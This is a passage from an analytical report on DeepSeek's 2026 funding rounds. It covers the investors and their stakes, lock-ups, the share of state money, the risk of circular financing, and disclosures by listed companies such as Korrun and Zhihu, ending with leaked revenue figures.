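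IT之家 puts Liang's direct and indirect holding at 67.42 percent. This is his economic interest, not his share of the votes, so it does not show whether he has the two-thirds majority needed for special resolutions. The figure may also be too high. In April Liu put Liang's effective ownership at 84.3 percent, which implies that he owned about 76 percent of Ningbo Cheng'en. If that share has not changed, the two rounds have reduced his interest to about 63.5 percent. A 67.42 percent interest would require him to own about 84 percent of Ningbo Cheng'en. He may have increased his share since April, for instance in connection with the 20 billion yuan he reportedly put in, but IT之家 does not explain how the figure was calculated.

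Some investors sought better terms through the managers of the funds they were joining, but were generally told there was no room to negotiate, according to a person familiar with the deal who spoke to 科创板日报 (*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, 2026). The newspaper also learned that one state-backed investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from such a structure. The state fund apparently got around that problem. Other state-owned companies, including China Mobile and China Telecom, joined the partnership on the same terms as private investors.

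### Whether the investors can sell

It is unclear whether the second-round investors also had to accept a five-year lock-up. The reports on the registry change describe the loss of votes but no contractual ban on selling. A summary above 动察Beating's article says most outside institutions agreed to five years, but doesn't distinguish between the two rounds. The article itself applies that condition only to first-round investors, whose wait is expected to last until 2031. It gives 2029 as the earliest date for the second round.

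The earlier date comes from a securities regulation. Anyone who buys into a Chinese company in the 12 months before it applies to list must keep the shares for 36 months from the date of purchase. If DeepSeek applies at the end of 2026, as the press expects, investors who bought in October or November could not sell before late 2029. If it waited until 2028, this rule would no longer cover them. No five-year lock-up has been reported for this round, but that is weak evidence that there is none, because the first round's lock-up became known only through unnamed sources.

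Even the first round's lock-up may end before 2031. According to 智东西's summary of The Information's report, it lapses if DeepSeek lists within the five years. If the company applied to list by the end of 2026, the 36-month rule would then cover those investors too, and they could sell from about the middle of 2029, a few months before the investors who joined in the autumn.

The registered owner of the second-round shares is a partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, rather than Tencent or CATL. Its general partner, Hangzhou Chengce, would normally decide when to sell the shares once any lock-up has ended. The investors may have negotiated a right to demand a sale, but that would be in the partnership agreement, which the public registry does not include.

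## Who invested and what they want from DeepSeek

Hangzhou Chengyan's 31 outside partners come from nearly every industry that a large AI developer buys from or sells to. They include funds of the battery maker CATL, two telecoms operators, makers of phones, cars and home appliances, and a fund linked to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Journalists covering the round haven't identified a supply contract between DeepSeek and any of these investors, and they have mostly inferred the investors' motives from the businesses the investors are in.

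### The 31 partners

The official register dates the change of partners to 17 November, according to 中新经纬's *超30家公司入股梁文锋旗下企业，中信证券、兆易创新在列，小红书、Vivo等间接入股* (2026). Two days later, 智东西 and 科创板日报 published the partners' percentage stakes. The sums in the table assume that every partner paid the same price as Tencent, about 1.045 billion yuan per percentage point.

Both outlets report only that Shixi Capital's fund has a stake of more than 3.3 percent. Subtracting the other partners' stakes from the total leaves 3.348 percent, or 3.5 billion yuan.

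| Kind | Partner | Share of Hangzhou Chengyan | Implied sum (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Tencent | 9.5653% | 10.0 |
| Internet | Meituan Longzhu (linked to the food delivery company Meituan) | 2.8696% | 3.0 |
| Internet | NetEase (games) | 2.3913% | 2.5 |
| Internet | Ctrip (travel) | 1.4348% | 1.5 |
| Internet | Xiaohongshu (social media) | 0.9565% | 1.0 |
| Telecoms | China Mobile | 7.6522% | 8.0 |
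| Telecoms | China Telecom | 2.8696% | 3.0 |
| Chips | Shixi Capital's fund | about 3.348% | 3.5 |
| Chips | Fund linked to SMIC | 1.5974% | 1.67 |
| Chips | GigaDevice (memory chips) | 1.4348% | 1.5 |
| Energy | CATL: Xiamen Shidai Yiyuan | 4.9198% | 5.14 |
| Energy | CATL: Xiamen Shidai Shenyuan | 4.4410% | 4.64 |
| Energy | CATL: Fujian Shidai Zeyuan | 0.2045% | 0.21 |
| Devices and manufacturing | vivo (phones) | 2.8696% | 3.0 |
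| Devices and manufacturing | Midea (home appliances) | 2.8696% | 3.0 |
| Devices and manufacturing | Luxshare (electronics assembly) | 2.7739% | 2.9 |
| Devices and manufacturing | Geely (cars) | 0.9565% | 1.0 |
| State finance | CITIC Securities | 7.6522% | 8.0 |
| State finance | Fund linked to the insurer China Life | 4.7826% | 5.0 |
| State finance | CICC's fund with the steelmaker HBIS | 1.4348% | 1.5 |
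| State finance | CICC Pucheng | 0.4783% | 0.5 |
| Venture capital and private equity | Monolith | 7.1740% | 7.5 |
| Venture capital and private equity | Boyu Capital | 3.3479% | 3.5 |
| Venture capital and private equity | CPE | 3.3479% | 3.5 |
| Venture capital and private equity | Loyal Valley Capital | 3.3479% | 3.5 |
| Venture capital and private equity | Shixiang | 3.3479% | 3.5 |
| Venture capital and private equity | IDG Capital | 3.3236% | 3.47 |
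| Venture capital and private equity | Gaorong Capital | 2.8696% | 3.0 |
| Venture capital and private equity | Legend Capital | 2.8696% | 3.0 |
| Venture capital and private equity | Hengdian Capital | 1.4348% | 1.5 |
| Venture capital and private equity | Hongzhuo Capital | 1.4348% | 1.5 |

Venture capital and private equity firms supplied about 34 billion yuan, a third of the round, and the internet companies supplied 18 billion. Some partners could go in more than one group. For example, Shixi Capital is an investment firm, but GigaDevice helped found it and it invests mainly in semiconductors.

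A named partner may have invested other people's money. Monolith's fund raised its 7.5 billion yuan from listed companies and other backers. According to 智东西, The Information attributes CATL's 10 billion yuan investment to the company and its chairman together, so some of that money may be the chairman's own.

### CATL and Tencent

CATL has the clearest commercial motive. The Information reported that CATL was pushing aggressively to sell power equipment to AI data centres while it prepared to join the first round. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *CATL considers DeepSeek investment amid massive funding round and AI infrastructure push* also connects the investment with CATL's expansion into AI infrastructure. Data centres use large batteries for backup power and to even out swings in consumption when thousands of processors start or stop together. An AI developer building data centres is therefore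 an obvious customer.

Sales to DeepSeek alone could hardly justify CATL's investment, though. CATL and its affiliates have put in about 15 billion yuan over the two rounds. According to press reports that 邹 cited in August, DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, including rented servers, chips and other computing equipment. Even if DeepSeek bought all its batteries from CATL, the profit would be small next to 15 billion yuan. CATL must also expect the shares to rise, or hope that its connection with DeepSeek will help it sell to other data centres. Its first-round shares had gained about 40 percent on paper by the time it doubled its contribution from 5 to 10 billion yuan.

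Tencent invested 10 billion yuan in each round. 第一财经 points out that internet platforms have social, content and shopping services where DeepSeek's models could be useful. But Tencent can use the models without owning shares, because DeepSeek publishes them openly. Tencent added R1 to its chatbot Yuanbao in February 2025, more than a year before it became a shareholder.

A stake might bring Tencent technical help, early notice of new models or lower prices on DeepSeek's own service. It is also a hedge against Tencent's Hunyuan models losing users to DeepSeek, since Tencent's shares in DeepSeek would then probably gain value. None of these motives is documented, and Tencent may simply regard DeepSeek as a good investment.

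A person familiar with the deal told 科创板日报 that some of the internet platforms in the round would do business with DeepSeek, which is the closest thing to evidence of cooperation. The newspaper doesn't identify the platforms or the projects. Tencent could be one of the platforms, but so could Meituan, NetEase, Ctrip or Xiaohongshu.

### The chip investors and the missing CXMT

GigaDevice designs memory chips and pays other companies to manufacture them. Zhu Yiming, who controls it, also founded and chairs CXMT, a large Chinese maker of DRAM, the working memory in servers and phones. In August, people involved in the deal told 邹 that Shixi Capital planned to invest about 5 billion yuan, including about 1.5 billion for GigaDevice. Two investors close to Shixi said Zhu was directing the investment himself.

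The registered stakes match that plan almost exactly. GigaDevice became a partner directly rather than through the Shixi fund, but its 1.5 billion yuan and the fund's 3.5 billion add up to the planned 5 billion.

It is less certain that CXMT itself invested. The Information named both CXMT and Zhu as investors, without giving the amounts, but CXMT is not one of the 31 partners. *存储巨头长鑫科技出手做LP，半导体产业资本加速布局* (姚, 2026) reports that CXMT has invested in several chip funds through its wholly owned subsidiary Changxin Xinju, which is not a partner either. 21世纪商业评论's *朱一明，投了梁文锋* (2026) describes several more CXMT investment vehicles, none of which are partners.

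If CXMT invested, it most likely did so through the Shixi fund. The fund's full name is Hangzhou Shixi Zhaoyi No. 1, and Zhaoyi is GigaDevice's Chinese name. The fund's list of partners would show whether CXMT is a member. Without that list, the registry supports an investment by GigaDevice and by a fund that Zhu reportedly steers, while the claim about CXMT depends on The Information and the outlets that repeated it. The Information may have seen who backed the fund, or it may have associated Zhu's investment with CXMT because it is his best-known company.

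21世纪商业评论 interprets Zhu's stake as an insurance policy on demand for CXMT's and GigaDevice's products over the next decade. He used to invest mainly in suppliers to the chip industry, such as makers of equipment and materials. DeepSeek is on the demand side, because large models need computing power, which in turn requires memory.

GigaDevice's stake in DeepSeek would probably be poor insurance against a fall in memory sales, because a collapse in AI spending would lower DeepSeek's valuation at the same time. A slump in the memory market cut GigaDevice's net profit by more than 90 percent in 2023, to 160 million yuan. A promise by DeepSeek to buy memory would protect it better, but none has been reported. A simpler explanation for the investment is that GigaDevice had money to invest. It earned 11.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026 and held about 18.9 billion yuan in cash at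 the end of September.

The Information also named SMIC as an investor, but the registered partner is a fund linked to 中芯聚源, an investment firm with ties to SMIC. It is not known how much of the fund's 1.67 billion yuan came from SMIC itself. SMIC makes chips that other companies design, including Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's AI processors. It would benefit if DeepSeek used more of these chips, although DeepSeek would buy them from the designers or from server makers. No public evidence shows that the fund's stake gives DeepSeek priority in SMIC's factories.

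### Telecoms operators and device makers

China Mobile and China Telecom invested 11 billion yuan between them. Both run cloud businesses with many corporate customers, which 第一财经 sees as their main connection with DeepSeek. They could rent servers to DeepSeek and sell its models to their own customers. DeepSeek rents servers, but the reports on the round don't name the companies it rents from.

Vivo and Midea may have invested because people could use an AI assistant through their phones and appliances, and Geely could use one in its cars. This explanation fits Luxshare less well, because it mainly makes components and assembles products for other brands. Its interest may have more to do with the cables and connectors it makes for data centres, but that is a guess.

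Like Tencent, these companies can use DeepSeek's open models without owning shares. Even if they had votes, their stakes would be too small to give them much influence. Geely invested 1 billion yuan for an indirect stake of about 0.17 percent, and vivo and Midea each invested 3 billion yuan for about 0.5 percent.

### How much came from the state

State-owned investors supplied about 27 percent of the second round, compared with 2 percent of the first, The Information reported. According to DoNews's account of that report, examples include China Mobile, China Telecom, CICC, CITIC Securities and China Life, which each invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan. Their amounts in the table of partners fall within that range if CICC's two stakes are added together.

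Together, these five fall just short of 27 percent. The next table adds state investors one at a time and compares the running total with the 105.5 billion yuan round.

| Investor added | Running total (billion yuan) | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile and China Telecom | 11.0 | 10.4% |
| CITIC Securities | 19.0 | 18.0% |
| China Life's fund | 24.0 | 22.7% |
| CICC's two partners | 26.0 | 24.6% |
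| National AI Industry Investment Fund, which is outside the partnership | 27.0 | 25.6% |
| One more investor, with 1.5 billion | 28.5 | 27.0% |

The last investor could be the SMIC-linked fund, since 智东西 describes SMIC as state-owned. The fund's 1.67 billion yuan would bring the share to 27.2 percent. The last investor could also be Hengdian Capital or Hongzhuo Capital, which invested 1.5 billion yuan each.

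The Information's figure for the technology companies' share helps to choose between them. TMTPost says that technology companies supplied 41.9 percent of the second round and venture capital 26.5 percent. With the state's 27 percent, these shares add up to only 95.4 percent. 智东西 gives about 42 percent as the technology companies' share of both rounds together, so TMTPost apparently mixed figures for one round with figures for two.

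Technology investors' 41.9 percent share of the 156.5 billion yuan raised over two rounds comes to 65.6 billion. Tencent, CATL, JD.com and NetEase put in 21 billion in June, and the internet, energy, chip and device groups put in 44.6 billion in the autumn, which adds up to the same amount. This total counts the SMIC-linked fund as a technology investor, which leaves Hengdian or Hongzhuo as the missing state investor. Hongzhuo is more likely because Hengdian belongs to a private conglomerate, but confirming this would require knowing who backs Hongzhuo's fund.

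The 27 percent figure also depends on what counts as state-owned. It includes CITIC Securities, whose largest shareholder, the state-owned CITIC group, holds well under half of it. Without CITIC Securities, the share would be about 19 percent. The share could also be higher, because state money may have entered through private funds. In August, 邹 listed an investment platform owned by the city of Hefei among the parties in talks, but none of the partners is clearly that platform. It may have dropped out or invested through another investor's fund.

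The national fund's 1 billion yuan was 2 percent of the first round if the total includes Liang's own 20 billion, and about 3 percent of what outsiders paid. Either way, the increase is large, from 1 billion yuan to roughly 28 billion in five months.

The round brought the state few additional votes because the new state investors all joined the partnership. Their choice suggests that control was not their main aim. The government can also influence an AI company in other ways, including through its power to approve AI services and stock listings. Many investors counted support for Chinese AI models among their reasons for taking part, according to 科创板日报. State-owned companies would naturally have this reason, but private ones might also have found it useful to be seen helping.

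### How DeepSeek chose

A person close to the deal told 科创板日报 that investors from the first round had priority in the second. Tencent, CATL, NetEase, Monolith, IDG Capital, Loyal Valley and Shixiang invested again, together supplying 40.5 billion yuan, or 38 percent of the round. JD.com is the only known outside investor from the first round that appears not to have joined the second, and none of the reports gives a reason.

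People involved in the deal told 邹 that, among the newcomers, Liang preferred industrial companies that could help DeepSeek. A manager at a state-owned fund seeking a share of the round had to write a short text on how the fund could help the company.

This preference shows more in the variety of the investors than in the money. In June, four industrial companies supplied 21 billion yuan, about two thirds of the outside money. In the autumn, 15 industrial investors, counting CATL's three funds as one, supplied 55.6 billion, or 53 percent. That figure excludes industrial companies that invested through venture capital funds. 科创板日报 reports that DeepSeek accepted some of these companies only if they invested that way. The named investors in the first round included no chip company or telecoms operator.

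DeepSeek also checked the names of the funds' backers, as it had in June. Several fund managers wanted to bring in the same investor, who dropped out of the deal after failing the check. Those who passed received little material about the company and had almost no chance to negotiate. First-round investors had reportedly obtained a right to privileged financial information, so newcomers may have had to decide with less information than existing shareholders.

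The state-backed investor stayed out because its rules did not allow the partnership structure, and some other potential investors decided to wait after calculating their expected returns net of taxes and other costs. At the second round's price, the registered shares are worth 605.5 billion yuan. An investor who paid that price and wants 10 percent a year for three years, until late 2029, needs them to be worth about 806 billion yuan by then, a third more. Fees, taxes and any new shares that DeepSeek issues in the meantime would raise that target. 邹 found that second-round investors asked more questions about how they would eventually sell, while many in the first round had been happy just to get in.

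### What the mix is worth to DeepSeek

智东西 argues that the range of investors could give DeepSeek closer ties with chipmakers, manufacturers and telecoms operators while advanced computing power is scarce. The argument is most convincing for products in short supply, such as memory, because a manufacturer that can't serve every customer may well favour a company in which its chairman has invested. A supplier's shareholding matters less for batteries and ordinary cloud services, which are easier to find. None of the investors can remove the American export controls that make Nvidia's best chips scarce in China.

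DeepSeek also seems to value such ties. In August it paid 141 million yuan for shares in the robot maker Unitree's stock market listing and agreed to hold them for 36 months, according to 邹. The shares were reserved for strategic investors, which Unitree said included large companies that were working with it or hoped to over the long term.

The same ties also raise a common worry about AI investment, which is circular financing. A supplier buys shares in a customer, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. The supplier can then report higher sales, but much of the apparent demand is its own money coming back. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and the sales. TMTPost reports that some people in the Chinese industry share this worry about AI investment and also doubt that DeepSeek has a clear path to profit.

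When CXMT listed its shares in July, Liang's two hedge fund firms received about 175 million yuan's worth in what looks like an ordinary allotment. Those shares gained more than 800 million yuan on the first day, and three months later CXMT's chairman was reported to be investing in DeepSeek. Critics can point to that sequence, but 澎湃新闻's *113家私募打新长鑫科技获配，梁文锋旗下幻方、九章拿下私募最大份额* (2026) shows that 113 private fund managers received shares in the same part of the offering. Liang's High-Flyer got 133.0 million yuan's worth, while two competitors, Jiukun and Yanfu, got 133.4 million and 132.9 million. Liang received more in total only because he controls a second firm. The buyers were the two firms' funds, not DeepSeek.

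The second round could be only partly circular. According to the investor table, CATL, the telecoms operators and the chip investors put in 27.7 billion yuan. Adding Tencent, which rents out servers, brings the total to 37.7 billion, or 36 percent of the round. Even if DeepSeek spent all of that on these investors' products, nearly two thirds of the money would have come from others. Much of DeepSeek's spending is also likely to go on servers with Nvidia chips, and Nvidia is not an investor.

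The price supports the same conclusion. Venture capital firms with nothing to sell to DeepSeek paid the same price per share as the suppliers, who might have been willing to overpay in the hope of winning orders. The suppliers also have no votes they could use to steer orders to themselves.

Sales from DeepSeek to its investors are harder to dismiss. The internet companies, device makers and telecoms operators that invested are all possible customers. DeepSeek's revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was about 475 million yuan, less than half of what Xiaohongshu alone invested in the second round. At that level, orders from a few shareholders could have made the business look noticeably stronger before a listing. Revenue has grown quickly since, so the same effect would now require larger orders.

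A prospectus would have to name DeepSeek's largest customers, but it might not include all of DeepSeek's sales to its investors. Chinese listing rules generally treat a shareholder as a related party only if it holds at least 5 percent, and Tencent, the largest outside investor, has a look-through stake of about 4 percent.

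## What listed companies have disclosed about their stakes

Several listed companies hold small stakes in DeepSeek and have to account to their own shareholders for how they spend money. Their announcements are the firmest evidence on either funding round, because a company's board issues them in its own name and regulators can punish it for false statements, while an unnamed source risks very little by getting a number wrong. But each company describes only its own investment, which is usually well under 1 percent of DeepSeek.

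### When a company has to announce an investment

The Hong Kong exchange uses several ratios to compare the size of a deal with the size of the company. One divides the price by the buyer's market value. If the highest ratio reaches 5 percent, the company must announce the deal. At 25 percent, the deal becomes a "major transaction", and the company must also send shareholders a circular with the details and get their approval at a meeting.

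On the mainland, the usual threshold for disclosure is 10 percent of a company's assets. Shenzhen-listed companies also have to announce investments they make alongside professional fund managers, even small ones. The picture agency Visual China, for example, announced a 10 million yuan investment in one of Monolith's funds (姚, 2026, *豪掷15亿元做LP，知乎要投AI与机器人*).

Because these thresholds rise with a company's size, the largest companies investing in DeepSeek have the least duty to disclose. GigaDevice's 1.5 billion yuan equals about 8 percent of its cash alone, and 10 billion yuan matters even less to Tencent or CATL. So the figures for the direct investors, including Luxshare and China Telecom, come from the registry and the press. The useful filings come from companies that joined through a fund or are small enough for the investment to matter.

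### Korrun's filing and the price of the first round

On 16 July, two days after the first round appeared in the business registry, the luggage maker Korrun announced that a subsidiary had put 40 million yuan into a Monolith fund called Tianjin Lisi Xingling. The fund had invested all of its 2.9 billion yuan in Hangzhou Chengli, the partnership used for the first round, which gave it an indirect stake of 0.8265 percent in DeepSeek. Korrun's indirect stake was 0.0114 percent.

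证券时报's *300577间接入股，DeepSeek最新估值曝光* (2026) values DeepSeek at about 350.9 billion yuan, based on a price of 40 million yuan for a 0.0114 percent stake. This is a post-money valuation, because the percentages date from after the new shares were registered.

The filing also makes it possible to check the amount raised, which the registry percentages alone did not. Monolith's fund held 9.70 percent of Hangzhou Chengli. If all the partners paid the same price, they invested a total of 29.9 billion yuan, close to the 30 billion that unnamed sources had reported. Korrun's figures cannot be used to check the further 20 billion yuan that Liang reportedly contributed himself.

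According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek估值曝光* (2026), the *Financial Times* had earlier reported a post-money valuation of $52 billion, or about 352.5 billion yuan, which was nearly exact. 叶 (2026) noted in *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人* that market talk of 400 billion yuan had been too high.

Two other Shenzhen-listed companies published their stakes the same evening, and the three filings seemed to disagree.

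| Company | Investment (million yuan) | Published stake | Implied valuation (billion yuan) | Stake at Korrun's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korrun (luggage) | 40 | 0.0114% | 350.9 | 0.0114% |
| Andon Health (medical devices) | 750 | 0.21% | 357.1 | 0.214% |
| By-Health (supplements) | 130 | 0.04% | 325.0 | 0.037% |

Shanghai Securities News asked two experts about the gap. Tian Feng, who heads a research institute, thought investors might have paid different prices in different batches. Feng Bo, a venture investor, attributed it to rounding and to how the companies accounted for fund fees.

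Rounding is the better explanation, because By-Health and Korrun invested through the same fund, which bought its interest in DeepSeek at one price. Andon Health invested through another firm, Shixiang, but at Korrun's price Andon's stake would also round to the published figure. Andon's 750 million yuan was about half of Shixiang's total investment in the first round.

Monolith's first-round fund also contained some state money. 叶 found five state-backed investors among its partners, with a combined share of 21 percent, or about 610 million yuan. Adding that to the National AI Industry Investment Fund's 1 billion yuan raises the known state share of what outsiders paid in June from about 3 percent to about 5 percent.

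Korrun did not publish DeepSeek's assets, revenue or profit. It used a trade-secret exemption, saying that DeepSeek was at a critical stage of development.

### Zhihu's commitment to a second fund

The most informative filings on the second round come from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site listed in Hong Kong and New York. On 4 September one of its subsidiaries agreed to put 1.5 billion yuan into another Monolith fund, Tianjin Lisi Xingshen. Zhihu's *Major Transaction Subscription of the Fund* (2026), published two days later, describes the fund as a "blind pool", meaning that investors commit money before the manager has chosen what to buy. It does not mention DeepSeek. The manager planned to invest mainly in unlisted AI companies at an early or middle stage, and Zhihu would have no say in the choice.

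Zhihu's highest ratio was between 25 and 100 percent, so the deal counted as a major transaction and needed shareholder approval. Since the ratio of price to market value was below 100 percent, Zhihu's market value in early September must have been higher than its 1.5 billion yuan commitment to the fund. By 23 November its market value had fallen to HK$1.42 billion, about 1.2 billion yuan, which was less than the commitment.

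Zhihu sent shareholders the circular on 24 September and published a further announcement on 21 October, according to 凤凰网's *知乎通过基金间接投资DeepSeek，持股比例为低个位数* (2026). The October announcement may have reported the result of the vote. Shareholders must have approved the deal by early November, because the agreement required their consent and the Zhihu subsidiary had joined the fund by then. Their approval is weak evidence of what ordinary investors thought, because one class of Zhihu shares carries extra votes.

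On 23 November Zhihu voluntarily announced that the fund had invested in DeepSeek through an intermediate vehicle and held a "low single-digit" percentage. The fund, not Zhihu, had bought the stake, and shareholders had already approved the commitment.

The low single-digit percentage is the stake held by the fund, of which Zhihu owns less than 30 percent. A reader who saw only a headline like 凤凰网's could mistake it for Zhihu's own stake. TechNode's *Zhihu discloses indirect investment in DeepSeek through fund* (2026) distinguishes the two stakes and notes that Zhihu disclosed neither the sum it had invested nor its effective stake. The November announcement omitted both, but the 1.5 billion yuan figure had been public since September.

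### What Zhihu's money bought

Multiplying the ownership percentages at each of the three levels gives Zhihu's stake. Two of the percentages come from the registry, and the third is Zhihu's commitment divided by the size of the fund.

| What is calculated | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's stake in DeepSeek | 7.174% × 17.265% | 1.239% |
| Zhihu's share of the fund | 1.5 billion ÷ 7.52 billion | 19.95% |
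| Zhihu's look-through stake in DeepSeek | 19.95% × 1.239% | 0.247% |
| Value of that stake at the round's price | 0.247% × 605.5 billion | 1.50 billion yuan |

The business news site 36Kr also arrived at about 0.25 percent, according to 字母榜's *DeepSeek成了知乎的答案* (2026). The registry search service Tianyancha shows the same 19.95 percent for Zhihu's share of the fund and lists Zhihu as the largest limited partner, according to 中金在线's *账上资金42亿，知乎斥15亿间接投资DeepSeek，CEO周源：不会牺牲主业去投资* (2026).

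The fund grew during the autumn from 2.64 billion yuan, when it registered with the industry association in September, to 7.52 billion at closing, according to 观点网's *蜜雪冰城资本进阶* (2026). In September 姚 estimated a target of about 5 billion, because Zhihu had said that its 1.5 billion would make up no more than 30 percent of the fund. That limit meant the total would be at least 5 billion.

The fund put almost all of its money into DeepSeek. At the price Tencent paid, its stake cost 7.5 billion yuan, which left about 20 million. Hangzhou Chengyan is the fund's only holding, and it has practically no money left for the AI infrastructure, robotics and applications that Zhihu had listed among its areas of investment. The fund that Zhihu's shareholders voted on was supposed to choose among young AI companies, but it is invested in a single company worth about 600 billion yuan.

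Monolith may have planned from the start to invest in DeepSeek. It had priority as a first-round investor, and the funding talks had resumed a month before Zhihu signed. But no public document shows that Monolith had secured a place in the round by 4 September, and Zhihu told shareholders that the fund had not yet chosen its investment targets.

Each limited partner owes a management fee totaling a "mid-single digit percentage" of its contribution over the fund's term, unless the manager waives it. At 5 percent, Zhihu would owe 75 million yuan and the whole fund about 376 million, far more than the 20 million left over. The partners might pay the fee on top of their contributions, or the manager might collect it later or waive it. Monolith's first-round fund also invested all the money it had raised, so the firm seems to usually invest nearly all of a fund's money.

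Monolith's general partner also takes a share of any profit after investors get their contributions back. Zhihu did not publish the exact share. If it is a fifth, a common rate in the industry, Zhihu's gain would be about the same as if it directly owned 0.20 percent of DeepSeek.

The fund's size is also evidence against the 615.5 billion yuan valuation, at least for the shares now on the register. At that valuation, its stake would have cost 7.62 billion yuan, about 100 million yuan more than the fund had raised.

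### Whether Zhihu could afford it

At the end of September, Zhihu had 4.24 billion yuan in cash, deposits and short-term investments. It had probably not paid the fund by then, because it could hardly have held the shareholder vote within a week of sending out the circular. Paying its commitment would leave it with about 2.7 billion yuan, roughly a year's revenue.

Zhihu's commitment is about 40 times its 2025 adjusted net profit of 37.9 million yuan, its first such profit in about five years. In the third quarter of 2026, Zhihu made an adjusted loss of 30.8 million yuan.

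Analysts asked about the investment on the results call on 24 November. Zhou Yuan, Zhihu's founder and chief executive, called it a long-term strategic decision that followed thorough research. He said the company would not sacrifice its main business, financial stability or shareholders' long-term interests for strategic investments, and would continue to buy back its shares, according to 东方财富网's *知乎CEO周源回应间接投资DeepSeek* (2026).

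Zhou's assurance about the main business is believable, since Zhihu's losses are small compared with its remaining cash. But he did not really address the risk of putting more than a third of the company's cash into one unlisted business, through a fund with a seven-year term that the manager can extend by two years. Zhihu could also have paid that money, which was more than the market value of all its shares, to its shareholders to use themselves.

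Zhihu also argued that the fund might lead to cooperation. 字母榜 reports that four days after the November announcement, Zhihu agreed to let DeepSeek search its questions and answers, articles and trending topics. The deal is the clearest commercial link so far between DeepSeek and one of its indirect shareholders, but it may have little to do with the investment. A 0.25 percent stake without votes gives Zhihu no power over DeepSeek, and an AI developer would find a large archive of human answers useful whoever owned it.

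### The other companies in the fund

By 3 November the registry also listed the following companies, or their subsidiaries and affiliates, as partners in the fund:

- MetaX, which designs AI chips
- Bilibili, a video site
- Mixue, a chain of ice cream and tea shops
- Zijin Mining
- Litong Electronics
- GCL Energy Technology
- ENN Capital
- Amoytop Biotech
- Perfect World, which makes games
- By-Health, which had also invested in the first round

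观点网 attributes the odd mixture partly to Monolith's co-founder, Cao Xi. Citing people in the industry, it reports that Cao turned down some existing investors who wanted to invest more, because he was looking for "new resources".

Mixue has attracted the most attention, but no filing gives its contribution. 观点网 noted on 3 November that the sum was not public. A month later, *连卖奶茶的蜜雪都投DeepSeek，AI融资份额这么抢手的吗？* (细水长流账, 2026) put it at 500 million yuan and counted 40 limited partners in the fund. The column is self-published and doesn't name its source, so the figure is uncertain. If it is right, Mixue indirectly owns about 0.08 percent of DeepSeek. Mixue has more than 20 billion yuan in cash and deposits, so it could invest that much without having to announce it, whereas Zhihu had to hold a vote.

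细水长流账 also names the liquor maker Yanghe, the cosmetics company Proya, the clothing brand Septwolves and Zhong Shanshan, the founder of the bottled water company Nongfu Spring, as indirect shareholders. 叶 found some support for the claim about Yanghe. A fund of funds bearing the names of Yanghe and the brokerage Huatai is a partner in Monolith's first-round fund, with a stake of about 3.4 percent.

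MetaX is the partner with the most obvious interest in DeepSeek's spending, because DeepSeek could buy its chips. MetaX's money therefore adds to the part of the round that could be circular, but probably not by much, because all the partners other than Zhihu together put in about 6 billion yuan, less than 6 percent of the round. Monolith had invested in MetaX before MetaX went public in December 2025.

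Companies connected with Monolith do not necessarily have a stake in DeepSeek. Over the summer, Visual China, the games company Century Huatong, the recycling company Intco and Andon Health announced investments in a Monolith fund called Lisi Xingque. Two other Monolith funds are known to have invested in DeepSeek, but 姚 does not list DeepSeek among Xingque's holdings.

### Small stakes and sharp share price moves

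Korrun was worth about 4.1 billion yuan when it published its filing, so a 1 percent rise in its share price added as much value as its entire investment in DeepSeek. Over the three trading days from 15 to 17 July, the shares outperformed the market by more than 30 percentage points. Under Shenzhen's rules, a company whose shares move that much must check for undisclosed news and publish a notice. Korrun said that its business was normal and that the DeepSeek stake was purely financial and had no material effect on its results, according to 钛媒体's *开润股份：子公司间接投资DeepSeek，穿透持股比例为0.0114%* (2026).

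Part of the rise must have come before Korrun announced anything, because its exchange board limits daily price moves to 20 percent and only one trading day fell between the filing and the end of the period. Someone may have leaked the news, but investors could also have found Korrun's subsidiary by looking up the partners in Monolith's fund after the registry change of 14 July.

Andon Health disclosed its stake in a notice about abnormal trading, after its shares had risen by the daily limit several times in the preceding days. On 20 July they opened at the upper limit again but finished 8.5 percent below the previous close.

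Korrun, Andon Health and By-Health warned in their filings that DeepSeek had no direct connection with their main businesses. They added that the investment did not guarantee principal or return, that DeepSeek was at an early stage with a high valuation, and that they might have misjudged an industry they did not know well.

Zhihu's shares reacted similarly in November. They rose nearly 16 percent in New York overnight and were up 10 percent in Hong Kong by late morning on 24 November, according to 金融界's *知乎宣布间接投资DeepSeek，股价应声大涨10%* (2026). The Hong Kong gain was more than 12 percent by the afternoon, according to 格隆汇's *港股异动丨知乎大涨超12%，间接持股DeepSeek，AI资产价值迎重新定价* (2026). After four trading days it had reached about 28 percent, adding HK$390 million, or about 335 million yuan, to Zhihu's market value.

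That is more than a fifth of what Zhihu had invested, although the fund had paid the same price as everyone else in the round and so had no gain yet. The buyers may have expected DeepSeek to list at a much higher valuation. The content agreement of 27 November and a recovery in American share prices probably also contributed. Zhihu was also one of the few listed companies that gave small investors any exposure to DeepSeek, and some may have paid extra just for that.

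## DeepSeek's accounts, its valuation and Liang Wenfeng's fortune

Korrun omitted DeepSeek's revenue and profit from its filing, and DeepSeek publishes no accounts. Nearly everything outsiders know about DeepSeek's finances comes from one late-August article in The Information, *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*, which cited two people with knowledge of the company's financial data.

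### The leaked accounts

The most complete Chinese summary is 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026). The table's figures come from it, except for 2025 revenue, which is inferred from the roughly tenfold growth.

| | 2025, full year | January to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 48 million yuan | 475 million yuan |
| Net loss | 935 million yuan | 715 million yuan |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | 1.2 billion yuan | 11 billion yuan |
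| Gross margin, whole company | not reported | 44.6% |
| Gross margin, API | not reported | 82.9% |

The API is the paid interface through which other companies' software uses DeepSeek's models.

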